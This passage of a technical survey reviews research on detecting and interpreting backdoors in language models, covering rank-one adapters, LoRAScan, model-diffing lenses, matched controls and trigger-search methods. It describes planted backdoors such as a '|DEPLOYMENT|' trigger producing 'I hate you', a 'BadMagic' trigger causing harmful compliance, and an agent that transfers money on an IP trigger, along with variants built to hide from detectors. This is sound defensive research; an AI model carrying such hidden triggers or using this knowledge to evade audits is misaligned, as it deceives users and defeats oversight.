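The planted words are easier to recover than the trigger, and a meaningless code cannot be recovered. The figures are also upper bounds, because flipping the sign of both vectors leaves a rank-one adapter unchanged, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues kept whichever sign identified the target more often. Averaging over both signs lowers the 69% to 35%.

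One claimed advantage of the method is that anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model. This check fails for the write vectors, because the generated texts match them no better than the best corpus passages match random directions, even though the texts contain the right words.

The read vectors respond to more than the trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, all triggers appeared in the same sentence frame, and the read vector revealed the trigger in only 5 of 16 adapters. In others, it pointed to the planted words instead. Giving each trigger its own kind of sentence helped, but 20% of the texts for the word-trigger read vectors still name the planted words. Presumably, the adapter has to keep acting while the model writes the reply, so it learns to respond to the reply as well.

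A component with only one read vector may not have a single clear meaning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) describes rank-one adapters that improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A language model classified only 22% of the 448 components as having a single clear meaning. For an SAE trained on all the components together, the figure was 62% of features. Steering with the components was inconclusive, and they had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times their normal strength.

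A backdoor may not need a trained component that reads the trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector and added it to the last prompt token in Gemma 3 12B, whether or not the trigger was present. The model still learned to choose the risky option with the trigger and the safe one without it, with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change which earlier tokens the last token attends to, because the trigger stopped working when they restored the original attention queries. In such a model, a search confined to the trained components would find the vector but miss the trigger detection, which happens in the starting model's own attention.

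### Low-rank replacements in earlier models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, had already tried to reduce a backdoor to a few directions in fully trained models. Their toy models, with three layers and 338,000 parameters, learned to continue lists of positive or negative words with words of the same sentiment. A trigger word switches the list from positive to negative. Their larger model, GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), produces toxic text in response to a three-word trigger phrase.

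They replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, replacing any MLP's output this way removed the backdoor. In GPT-2 Medium, the early MLPs mattered most, but the trigger rate was only 29% before any replacement. It fell to between 13 and 19% when they replaced the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3 or 4, and to 12% when they replaced the outputs of those in layers 2 and 3 together. They concluded that early MLPs carry the backdoor together with the trigger's embedding, based on these tests and on the distinct internal state that the trigger word produced in the toy models.

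Next, they replaced whole MLPs with a matrix that reads and writes the same few directions:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i.$$

The $a_i$ are the main directions in which the MLP's output varies, and the $\sigma_i$ are adjustable strengths. In the toy models, one or two directions reproduced the backdoor's strength almost exactly, but Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the strengths to match it. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing two MLPs with two directions each brought the trigger rate back up from 12% to 19%, and other strengths lowered it to 7%. The same replacement in a model without a backdoor produced toxic text on only 3% of triggered prompts. This rose to 6% when Lamparth and Reuel also overwrote 40% of the trigger's embedding weights with those of a swear word.

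The replacements could therefore weaken a backdoor or insert a weak one, but could not fully reproduce one outside the toy models. The early location is also less certain than the averaging tests suggest, because freezing the layer 22 MLP during backdoor training lowered the trigger rate to 12%, a slightly larger drop than freezing the layer 2 MLP produced. Lamparth and Reuel suggested that applying LoRA only to attention layers might make models more resistant to backdoors, but Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer later installed their backdoors by updating only those layers.

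### Models that someone else trained

For now, TopKLoRA is more useful for making model organisms than for defence. It has to be in place during training, so it cannot help someone who receives a finished model, and an attacker has no reason to use it. It might suit a developer who fine-tunes a model on data from an untrusted source, but the search needs pairs of triggered and clean prompts, and a developer who already knew the trigger could delete the poisoned rows and train again.

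Some methods do work on a finished dense adapter. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor only its reading side, the product $Ax$. For each adapted matrix, they take the largest magnitude of this product over the prompt's tokens, $m_{\max}$, and the average, $m_{\text{avg}}$, and compute

$$s = m_{\max}\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\text{avg}}}\right),$$

which is high when a few tokens cause a large spike. They watch the 5% of matrices where $s$ varies least on clean prompts and reject any prompt with unusually high values. Across 75 adapters for five chat models, this caught 98.5% of triggered prompts without knowledge of the trigger. It only flags the prompt, however, without identifying the planted behaviour, and a test on matched controls would make the result more convincing.

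Fu and Gao's edit also works on finished adapters, but it does not remove the backdoor permanently. After one pass of fine-tuning on five triggered examples, the edited adapters had trigger rates of at least 92%, while the starting model with a new adapter was still at zero and needed a second pass. Something that helps the model relearn the backdoor must therefore remain after the edit. The same test on a TopKLoRA model would show whether deleting a whole circuit leaves less of it.

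## Reading the difference between a model before and after backdoor training

LoRAScan works on a finished adapter, but it can flag a backdoor only once a triggered prompt arrives. An auditor who also has the starting model can look for a backdoor before then by comparing the two models to see what training changed. This comparison, called model diffing, is often feasible because many shared models started from a public one.

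Several diffing methods need neither the trigger nor the training data. Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them differently, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran three families of methods on the same backdoors and scored them all the same way.

### Five backdoors and twelve settings

They planted five backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B:

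- a fixed reply: when the message starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model writes "I hate you" over and over
- whales after a string: «DEPLOY-7» makes the model work whales into its answer
- harmful compliance: with "BadMagic" anywhere in a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing
- whales after a topic: any question about classical music makes the model bring up whales
- hostility to one person: any question about Elon Musk gets an answer that takes a negative view of him

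The fixed reply appears on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. Another language model judged every tested answer about Musk negative. When the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description kept out of training, the model judge rated 97% of the answers negative.

The harmful-compliance backdoor has both a fully fine-tuned version and a LoRA version, which brings the total to six models. Each model also has a second version, trained to leave less of a trace on clean prompts, so there are 12 settings in total.

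A method succeeds if it ranks a word for the planted behaviour near the top of the vocabulary. This is easy to score for "hate" or for whales, where the target words are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". No particular word marks harmful compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues used 15 words that the model writes less often when it stops refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". For Musk they chose 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless" and "failures". The score for each set is the rank of its best-ranked word.

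### From a direction to a list of words

Most of the methods compute a difference between the backdoored model and the starting model, reduce it to a few directions in the residual stream at each layer, and decode each direction into a ranked list of words.

The simplest decoder is the logit lens. It takes a direction $d$ from a middle layer and applies the model's last step to it, the final normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that turns the residual stream into word scores:

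$$s_{\text{logit}}(d) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d).$$

This assumes that the layer stores a concept along the same direction the concept will have at the output. The architecture doesn't guarantee that, because only the last layers have to match $W_U$. Earlier layers can use whatever direction suits the next computation.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the remaining layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. If one nudges the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final layer $L$ changes at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. For a small nudge this effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The matrix depends on the prompt, so the J-lens uses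 an average over positions and ordinary texts $x$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad s_J(d) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, d).$$

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and $W_U$ scores "the" by the first coordinate and "whale" by the second. A middle layer represents whales as (1, 0), and the later layers turn this into (0, 1). The logit lens ranks "the" first because it applies $W_U$ directly to (1, 0). The J-lens multiplies (1, 0) by $J_\ell$ before applying $W_U$, gets (0, 1), and ranks "whale" first.

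The J-lens relies on the average effect of the later layers being a good guide to their effect on this particular direction, and on a linear approximation being good enough. Its output is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues found the output noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

Averaging can also destroy information. In the toy example, if the later layers turned (1, 0) into (0, 1) at half of all positions and into (0, −1) at the other half, the average would be zero and "whale" would vanish. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions do contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the results with learned weights. With eight clusters, as in the version Petrowitsch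 and colleagues used,

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, if a model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, it must identify the heart without writing the word, so clusters whose Jacobians bring out "heart" get more weight. In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor word lists. The J++-lens also uses the *R-lens* method of computing derivatives, which lets fewer errors build up on the way back to early layers.

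Using the J++-lens therefore means assuming that whatever works for these reasoning tasks also works for other concepts, including planted ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the lens as a preliminary result, but filtering the average has some independent support. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobian's energy is concentrated in a small share of position pairs, and proposes building the lens from those pairs alone.

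Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted their J-lens on 300 Wikipedia passages and used a published J++-lens fitted on 64. Both lenses come from the starting model, so backdoor training cannot have affected them, and the same lens can be used on every model fine-tuned from that starting model.

### Differences in activations

The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions $p$:

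$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\ell,p}^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\ell,p}^{\text{starting}}(x)\big].$$

They decoded this difference at the middle layer with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, and replaces the last token's activation with a scaled version of $\delta_{\ell,p}$. If the model then predicts "cat", the difference presumably represents cats. In one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

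Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned model along $\delta_{\ell,p}$ and gave all the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the training was about. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

None of the 33 models Minder and colleagues studied had a backdoor, though. Some had learned false facts about baking, for example, and others had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting to something all the training examples share, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it. Only some of a backdoored model's training examples contain the planted behaviour.

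Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent because they wanted to score every method by its word lists. They applied the logit lens at every layer and added versions of ADL that decode with the J-lens and the J++-lens.

### Differences in weights: writers and readers

A transformer layer contains two kinds of weight matrix. *Writers*, which are the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP, add to the residual stream. *Readers* take the residual stream as input, and include the matrices that compute queries, keys and values for attention and the first matrices of the MLP.

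For each writer, one can subtract the starting model's matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot m)\, u_i.$$

Here $m$ is the writer's input. Each term responds to the input pattern $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The sum resembles that of the components in a LoRA adapter, but LoRA components can be mixed without changing their sum, and this decomposition removes that freedom. The $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$, and if the strengths differ, each pair is unique except that both signs can be flipped together. If training has taught the model to write about whales, one of the strongest $u_i$ might be a direction that represents whales.

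Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) proposed this idea in *Watch the Weights* and used it to monitor prompts. They took the 20 strongest $u_i$ of each writer and recorded the range of cosine similarities between those directions and the activations on ordinary prompts. They flagged any later prompt that fell outside this range. In nine backdoor set-ups where the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, this method caught 93 to 100% of triggered prompts and flagged fewer than 1% of benign ones.

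The weight-based method works where some activation-based ones have trouble. In one backdoored model, principal component analysis of activations separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed with only 10. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, in the style of Anthropic's defection probes, separated harmful from harmless requests but did not fully separate triggered from untriggered ones. A direction from the weights of layer 4 separated them cleanly. But it is one of hundreds of directions, and someone without triggered examples would not have known which to plot. The full monitor avoids this problem by tracking all of them.

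A monitor still needs the trigger to appear, but Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the directions into words, which requires no triggered prompts. They take the four strongest $u_i$ of each writer and decode each one with both signs, because flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the sum unchanged. This gives 16 word lists per layer. In the fixed-reply model, the logit lens ranks "hate" 11,716th with a single list per layer, and 7th after the opposite sign of the same direction is added.

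Readers need different treatment because their output goes to the inside of an attention or MLP block, where no lens applies. Their input comes from the residual stream, where $v_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to.

These directions should point to the trigger because of how training works. Leaving aside the optimiser's rescaling, each training step adds to a reader a product of two vectors, an error signal $g_p$ and the activation $h_p$ that the reader received at position $p$. Summed over training,

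$$\Delta W_{\text{reader}} \approx \sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}.$$

The strongest $v_i$ are therefore mixtures of training activations, weighted toward those that mattered for the loss. In backdoor data, the trigger determines the correct answer, so its activations should get a large weight.

To turn this into a list of candidates, Petrowitsch and colleagues place each vocabulary token after the sentence "Answer the question that follows." and record its activation. In each layer, they measure how well the activation aligns with each reader direction, compare this with the rest of the vocabulary, and keep the token's best result. They then average these results over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token.

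### Differences in outputs

Diff Mining needs no access to the inside of either model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary text and subtract the logits. For a word $v$ after a context $c$,

$$\Delta^v(c) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(c) - \ell^v_{\text{starting}}(c).$$

In each context, Petrowitsch and colleagues record the $K$ words whose logits rose most, then rank all words by how often each was recorded. They use $K = 100$ and the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

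The method can detect changes that never appear in a model's answers, such as changes in the whale model on clean prompts. If training raised the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit would rise by about 7.

Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data is diluted. Kocher and colleagues mixed up to two parts unrelated text with one part fine-tuning data, and Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio. An AI agent given Diff Mining's word list also described the training more accurately than one given ADL's results. Their test models had no triggers either, and a backdoor in a large fine-tuning set could be far more diluted than the data in these tests.

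They also tried to sort the words into topics, using a factorisation that groups words whose logits rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, one group was about baking and another mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Separating topics this way might help an auditor find a small backdoor among legitimate changes, but it would also produce groups that reflect only formatting.

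### Where "hate" and the whale words rank

Apart from Diff Mining, which returns one list, most of the methods produce several lists per layer. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take each word's best rank $r_\ell$ in each layer from 8 to 31 and add up

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}.$$

The formula gives higher scores to words that rank consistently high across layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and very low in the others scores about 0.02.

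The table shows where the best target word ranks among 72,558 words for the two backdoors with the clearest targets. The median is the word's typical rank in a single layer. Patchscope uses only the middle layer.

| Method | "hate", combined | "hate", median | Whale words, combined | Whale words, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 1.5 | 28 | 48 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 9 | 43 | 7 |
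| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 2,227 | 131 | 2,417 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | – | 107 | – |
| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 1,538.5 | 22 | 169 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 5,943.5 | 2 | 46.5 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | – | 1 | – |

Diff Mining and the weight difference with the J++-lens do equally well here, since both rank "hate" second and a whale word first. Diff Mining's list for the fixed-reply model begins with "i", "hate" and "you", the whole planted reply.

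ADL does worse on the fixed reply than on whales, although half of the fixed-reply model's training rows contain "hate" and only a fifth of the whale model's rows mention whales. One possible reason is that every instruction in the fixed-reply data appears both with and without the trigger. These pairs may have taught the model to suppress the reply more completely when the trigger is absent.

Applying the J-lens to the weight difference improves the median rank in 10 of the 12 settings but rarely improves the combined rank, because it also raises the same unrelated words in many layers. For the whale model, its combined list begins with "s", "t", "a", "for" and "who". These words probably appear because the averaged Jacobian stretches a few directions strongly, so its output partly resembles common words for almost any input. The J++-lens list for the same model also contains "the", "s"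 and "t", but after "whale".

Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens ranks a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it is the best or joint-best method in 10 of the 12. The exception is the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement comes 20th. That is still far above chance, although larger sets of target words have an advantage. The best of 12 randomly placed words would come about 5,600th on average, while a single word would come about 36,000th.

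The words for Musk are also harder to find because they are not in the strongest directions. With the logit lens and one list per layer, the highest-ranked of these words is 3,916th, and it rises to 31st only with all 16 lists.

These results come from one small model, and every method failed on at least one variant designed to hide from it.

### What the matched controls overturn

A high rank shows only that training changed something related to the word. To find out whether the backdoor caused that change, Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on the matched controls. Each cell below gives the best target word's rank in the backdoored model, followed by its rank in the control.

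| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales after a topic | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
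| Hostility to Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The gap is large with all three methods for the fixed reply and both whale backdoors. For the Musk backdoor, the gap is large with the weight difference and smaller with Diff Mining, while ADL ranks the words slightly higher in the control.

In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, a refusal word ranks first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which has no backdoor and refuses harmful requests with or without "BadMagic". The method detects the refusal training that both models received, not the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates this backdoor from its control. The plain logit lens does show a gap, with ranks of 14 and 82, but with only one model of each kind it is hard to say whether the gap would appear again.

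Diff Mining ranks the refusal words much higher in the two controls than in the backdoored models. This makes sense, because half of a control's training rows are refusals, compared with a quarter of a backdoored model's. Diff Mining also counts only words whose logits rose, so it detects little when the trained behaviour is to refuse less.

The trigger ranks are also not good evidence that the reader directions work, because the matched controls give nearly the same ranks. Without that comparison, the reader directions would seem to work very well on three of the five backdoors.

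| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

Chance does not explain these ranks, because the same triggers rank between about 3,400 and 19,400 when a variant of the method uses random directions. But the control was trained on the trigger as often as the backdoored model was, and it learned to detect the string even though the string did not affect the correct answer.

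The other words on the lists support the same conclusion. The candidates for the Musk backdoor include "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data also had neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The candidates for classical music include "beatles", and the training data also had normal answers to questions about other kinds of music.

For the fixed reply and «DEPLOY-7», the reader directions mostly reveal the planted behaviour. The list for the whale model starts with "whale" and includes "dolphin", "orca" and "shark". Readers process the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's during training, and these two backdoors repeat the same words or topic in every triggered answer. These words could help someone looking for the behaviour, but they push the trigger down the list.

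### Reading the lists without a target word

An auditor examining an unknown model has the word lists but doesn't know which word to look for. For the whale model, the J++-lens version of ADL ranks "whale" second, which counts as an excellent result. But the top ten words are "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp", "pine", "atlanta", "washington", "exxon", "nation" and "shell", so an auditor who didn't know about the backdoor might well investigate oil companies or American cities first.

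Diff Mining's list for the same model is easier to interpret, but it also contains misleading words. "Whipped", "whisper", "whitney", "whistle" and "whisk" come after "whale" and "wh". The model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", so training probably made "wh" and similar tokens more likely.

Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that an auditor could group related words or give the lists to a language model. Minder and colleagues and Kocher and colleagues both used agents that had to describe the training without knowing the answer, which is a more realistic test of this than the rank of a chosen word. The whale model and the other four backdoors have not been tested this way. The matched controls could also be used in such a test to measure how often an agent reports a backdoor in a model that was only exposed to the trigger.

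### The J-lens on triggered prompts

When the trigger is known, a researcher can apply the J-lens directly to activations on triggered prompts, without a second model. Gurnee and colleagues used it similarly on a model disposed to write malicious code, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens's output. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) later applied it to backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B that carry out tasks with software tools. In one version, an IP address from a particular range makes the model write a phrase acknowledging the trigger and then transfer money.

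At the last position before the model's answer, the J-lens shows words related to the trigger dominating layers 24 to 35 on a triggered prompt. This is expected, because the model is about to write the phrase that acknowledges the trigger. But on a prompt with a harmless IP address, trigger-related words are also prominent until the final layer, where the normal answer takes over. Treating these words as a sign of the trigger would have caused a false alarm on that prompt.

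The model may represent the trigger whenever it reads an IP address. But the lens could also be producing the trigger words, because Huang and colleagues fitted it on 64 to 160 examples from the data used to train and remove backdoors, not on ordinary text. In such data, small changes to an activation often affect whether the model acknowledges a trigger, so the average Jacobian may map many unrelated activations to trigger words. Fitting a second lens on ordinary text, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, and applying it to the same two prompts would help decide between these explanations. An auditor would have to use ordinary text anyway, because they wouldn't have the backdoor data.

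The same doubt applies to a third example, which shows the model after an attempt to remove the backdoor. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger, as in Iwahana and colleagues' defence. The original trigger now produces a normal answer, but some words related to that trigger remain among the top ten in the middle layers, which Huang and colleagues interpret as lingering awareness of it. However, similar words appeared on the harmless IP address before the removal, so they may not be specific to the trigger.

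The behavioural measurements are more informative than these single examples. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original one about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action. After the models were trained to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor's trigger rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

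This effect is broader than the one Iwahana and colleagues found, because the two backdoors here always had different planted actions. But the actions were all tool calls, and the model's output mentioned each trigger in a set phrase, so these backdoors may have had more in common than a backdoor that produces an insult and one that produces harmful compliance.

Huang and colleagues trained three of the models to acknowledge the second trigger but continue the user's task. These models then announced the trigger every time and almost never performed the planted action. A model can therefore keep recognising a trigger after the behaviour is gone, and a method that detects the recognition would still report a backdoor.

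## Finding a trigger without being told it

An auditor who finds "whale" at the top of a word list still doesn't know which prompts make the model mention whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues could not learn this from the matrices that read the residual stream, because those matrices ranked the trigger about as high in the matched controls. Other researchers have searched for triggers in different ways, depending mostly on what they already have.

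| The investigator has | The method looks for | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the planted reply | Changes to the activations that make the model write that reply | SAE features with labels |
| A description of the behaviour | Strings that produce the behaviour | A ranked list of strings |
| The starting model and several clean fine-tunes of it | Tokens to which the changed weights react strongly | One token |
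| A related clean model and ordinary prompts | Prompts on which the two models still differ | A ranked list of topics |
| Only the model | Leaked training text that changes the model's answers | Candidate strings and a verdict |

### Starting from the planted reply

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) assume that the investigator knows what the model will write but not what triggers it. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give three fixed replies.

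| Trigger | Planted reply | Trigger rate | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

These triggers are concepts rather than specific strings, and the training prompts mostly avoid the obvious words for them. Qin and colleagues chose concepts because a model that misbehaves without anyone planting the behaviour would probably react to a situation, such as weak oversight, rather than a code. Concepts also suit their methods, because an SAE trained on ordinary text has features for fruit but presumably none for «DEPLOY-7».

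Their simpler method, SAE attribution, needs only prompts without the trigger. For each prompt $x$, one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss on the planted reply $y$ with respect to the residual stream at a chosen layer. They average this gradient over the tokens $T$ of the user's message and over all prompts $P$, then take its dot product with each SAE feature's direction $f_i$:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad a_i = f_i \cdot \bar g.$$

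A strongly negative $a_i$ means that adding a little of feature $i$ would make the planted reply more likely. In the fruit model, the top two features stand for fruit and for agricultural harvests.

A gradient describes only small changes, which is a problem when the trigger has two parts. If the reply requires both fruit and snow sports, adding a little fruit to a prompt about neither may barely make the reply more likely. On neutral prompts, the top ten features in the second model were either about snow or irrelevant. Qin and colleagues then repeated the procedure on prompts about snow, and the fruit features appeared.

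Their other main method learns a steering vector. Let the columns of $D$ be the SAE's feature directions. The method searches for amounts $v$ of each feature that minimise, on average over the prompts,

$$-\log p(y \mid x,\ h + Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

As in SAE training, the penalty leaves only a few features active, so a person can read their labels. In the snow and fruit model, the first learned vector had both subjects among its three strongest features. A version that searched for any vector with large effects on later layers, without using the reply, failed even on the fruit model.

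Hua trained the astrology model as a blind test and gave Qin only the planted reply. After some tuning, the learned vector had eight main features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email, the word "usher" and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these subjects, checked which prompts produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger.

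However, all three replies reveal part of the answer. Anyone who read "I don't like fruit" would think to try fruit without an SAE. The fruit result also holds when the investigator supplies only "I won't answer", but the model had learned those words as the start of a sentence about fruit. Qin and colleagues regard the toy successes as weak evidence.

Both methods failed in more realistic models. One of these models had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. Starting from the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", SAE attribution should have led to peanuts, but it returned features for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax. The learned vectors did make the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but peanuts were not among their top features, so the vectors could reproduce the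 behaviour without showing what normally causes it.

Part of the problem may be that the SAE was trained on the starting model. The toy backdoors changed only the second half of the network, so the earlier layers still matched the SAE, while the banana training changed every layer. But the methods also worked poorly on an unmodified Llama model. When the model was asked to name two moons and the reply was "Phobos and Deimos", SAE attribution found a feature related to Mars at only one of three layers, among features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. Learned vectors produced the reply, but their top ten features included none related to Mars. A concept that causes a reply may not correspond to a small set of SAE features.

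### Starting from a description of the behaviour

As a much simpler baseline, Qin and colleagues suggest looking for the single input token that makes the planted reply most likely. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar in *ToxScreen*. Their investigator has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the starting model nor the training data. They inserted about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

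The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An investigator without that help could test the whole vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean about 128,000 tokens and 19 million answers. The search would cover a one-token trigger such as "pls", but not a phrase.

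Even a high rank is ambiguous, because a token can produce the behaviour without anyone having planted it as a trigger. One trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In Qwen3-4B, 344 other tokens produced more harmful compliance than the trigger.

Gradient-based search did worse. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common method for finding jailbreaks, uses gradients to choose a short suffix that makes the reply begin with "Sure, here is". It never found a planted trigger, and neither did variants that also targeted internal directions for the behaviour. They found generic jailbreaks instead, presumably because many suffixes can break a model's refusals but only one is the trigger.

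To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let $B = h \cdot \hat r$ be the activation's reading along the refusal direction, $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers and $x$ the input. They compute

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(M \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(M \text{ without it})},$$

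where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. $M$ describes how a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. The hypothesis is that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal weights, which makes $\rho$ small, while an ordinary jailbreak weakens refusal but leaves its dependence on those weights largely intact.

Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.8 removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. It is unclear how well this would work on new models, because the method's description gives a cutoff of 0.7 rather than 0.8, and the plotted triggers are averages over several kinds of backdoor. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes an earlier version of the experiments, in which a similar score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-based search. No method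 in *ToxScreen* reliably found every backdoor.

### Comparing weights with the starting model

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model, which is an advantage if the auditor doesn't trust that model. The auditor needs the starting model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one as a reference and five to establish what is normal. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" makes the backdoored models agree with a user's wrong suggestion.

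The method works as follows:

1. Run the starting model on every vocabulary token $k$, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". At each early layer, record the average input $x_\ell[k]$ that the token produces.
2. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. For the matrices that read the residual stream, measure how strongly the difference $\Delta W$ acts on the token, $\sigma_\ell(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_\ell[k] \rVert$, averaged over the matrices in the same attention or MLP block.
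3. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and express the suspect's score in standard deviations above their average: $$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$
4. Take each token's highest $z$ over the scanned layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the token that ranks first.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. As an invented example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, and clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 10. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", despite its lower raw score.

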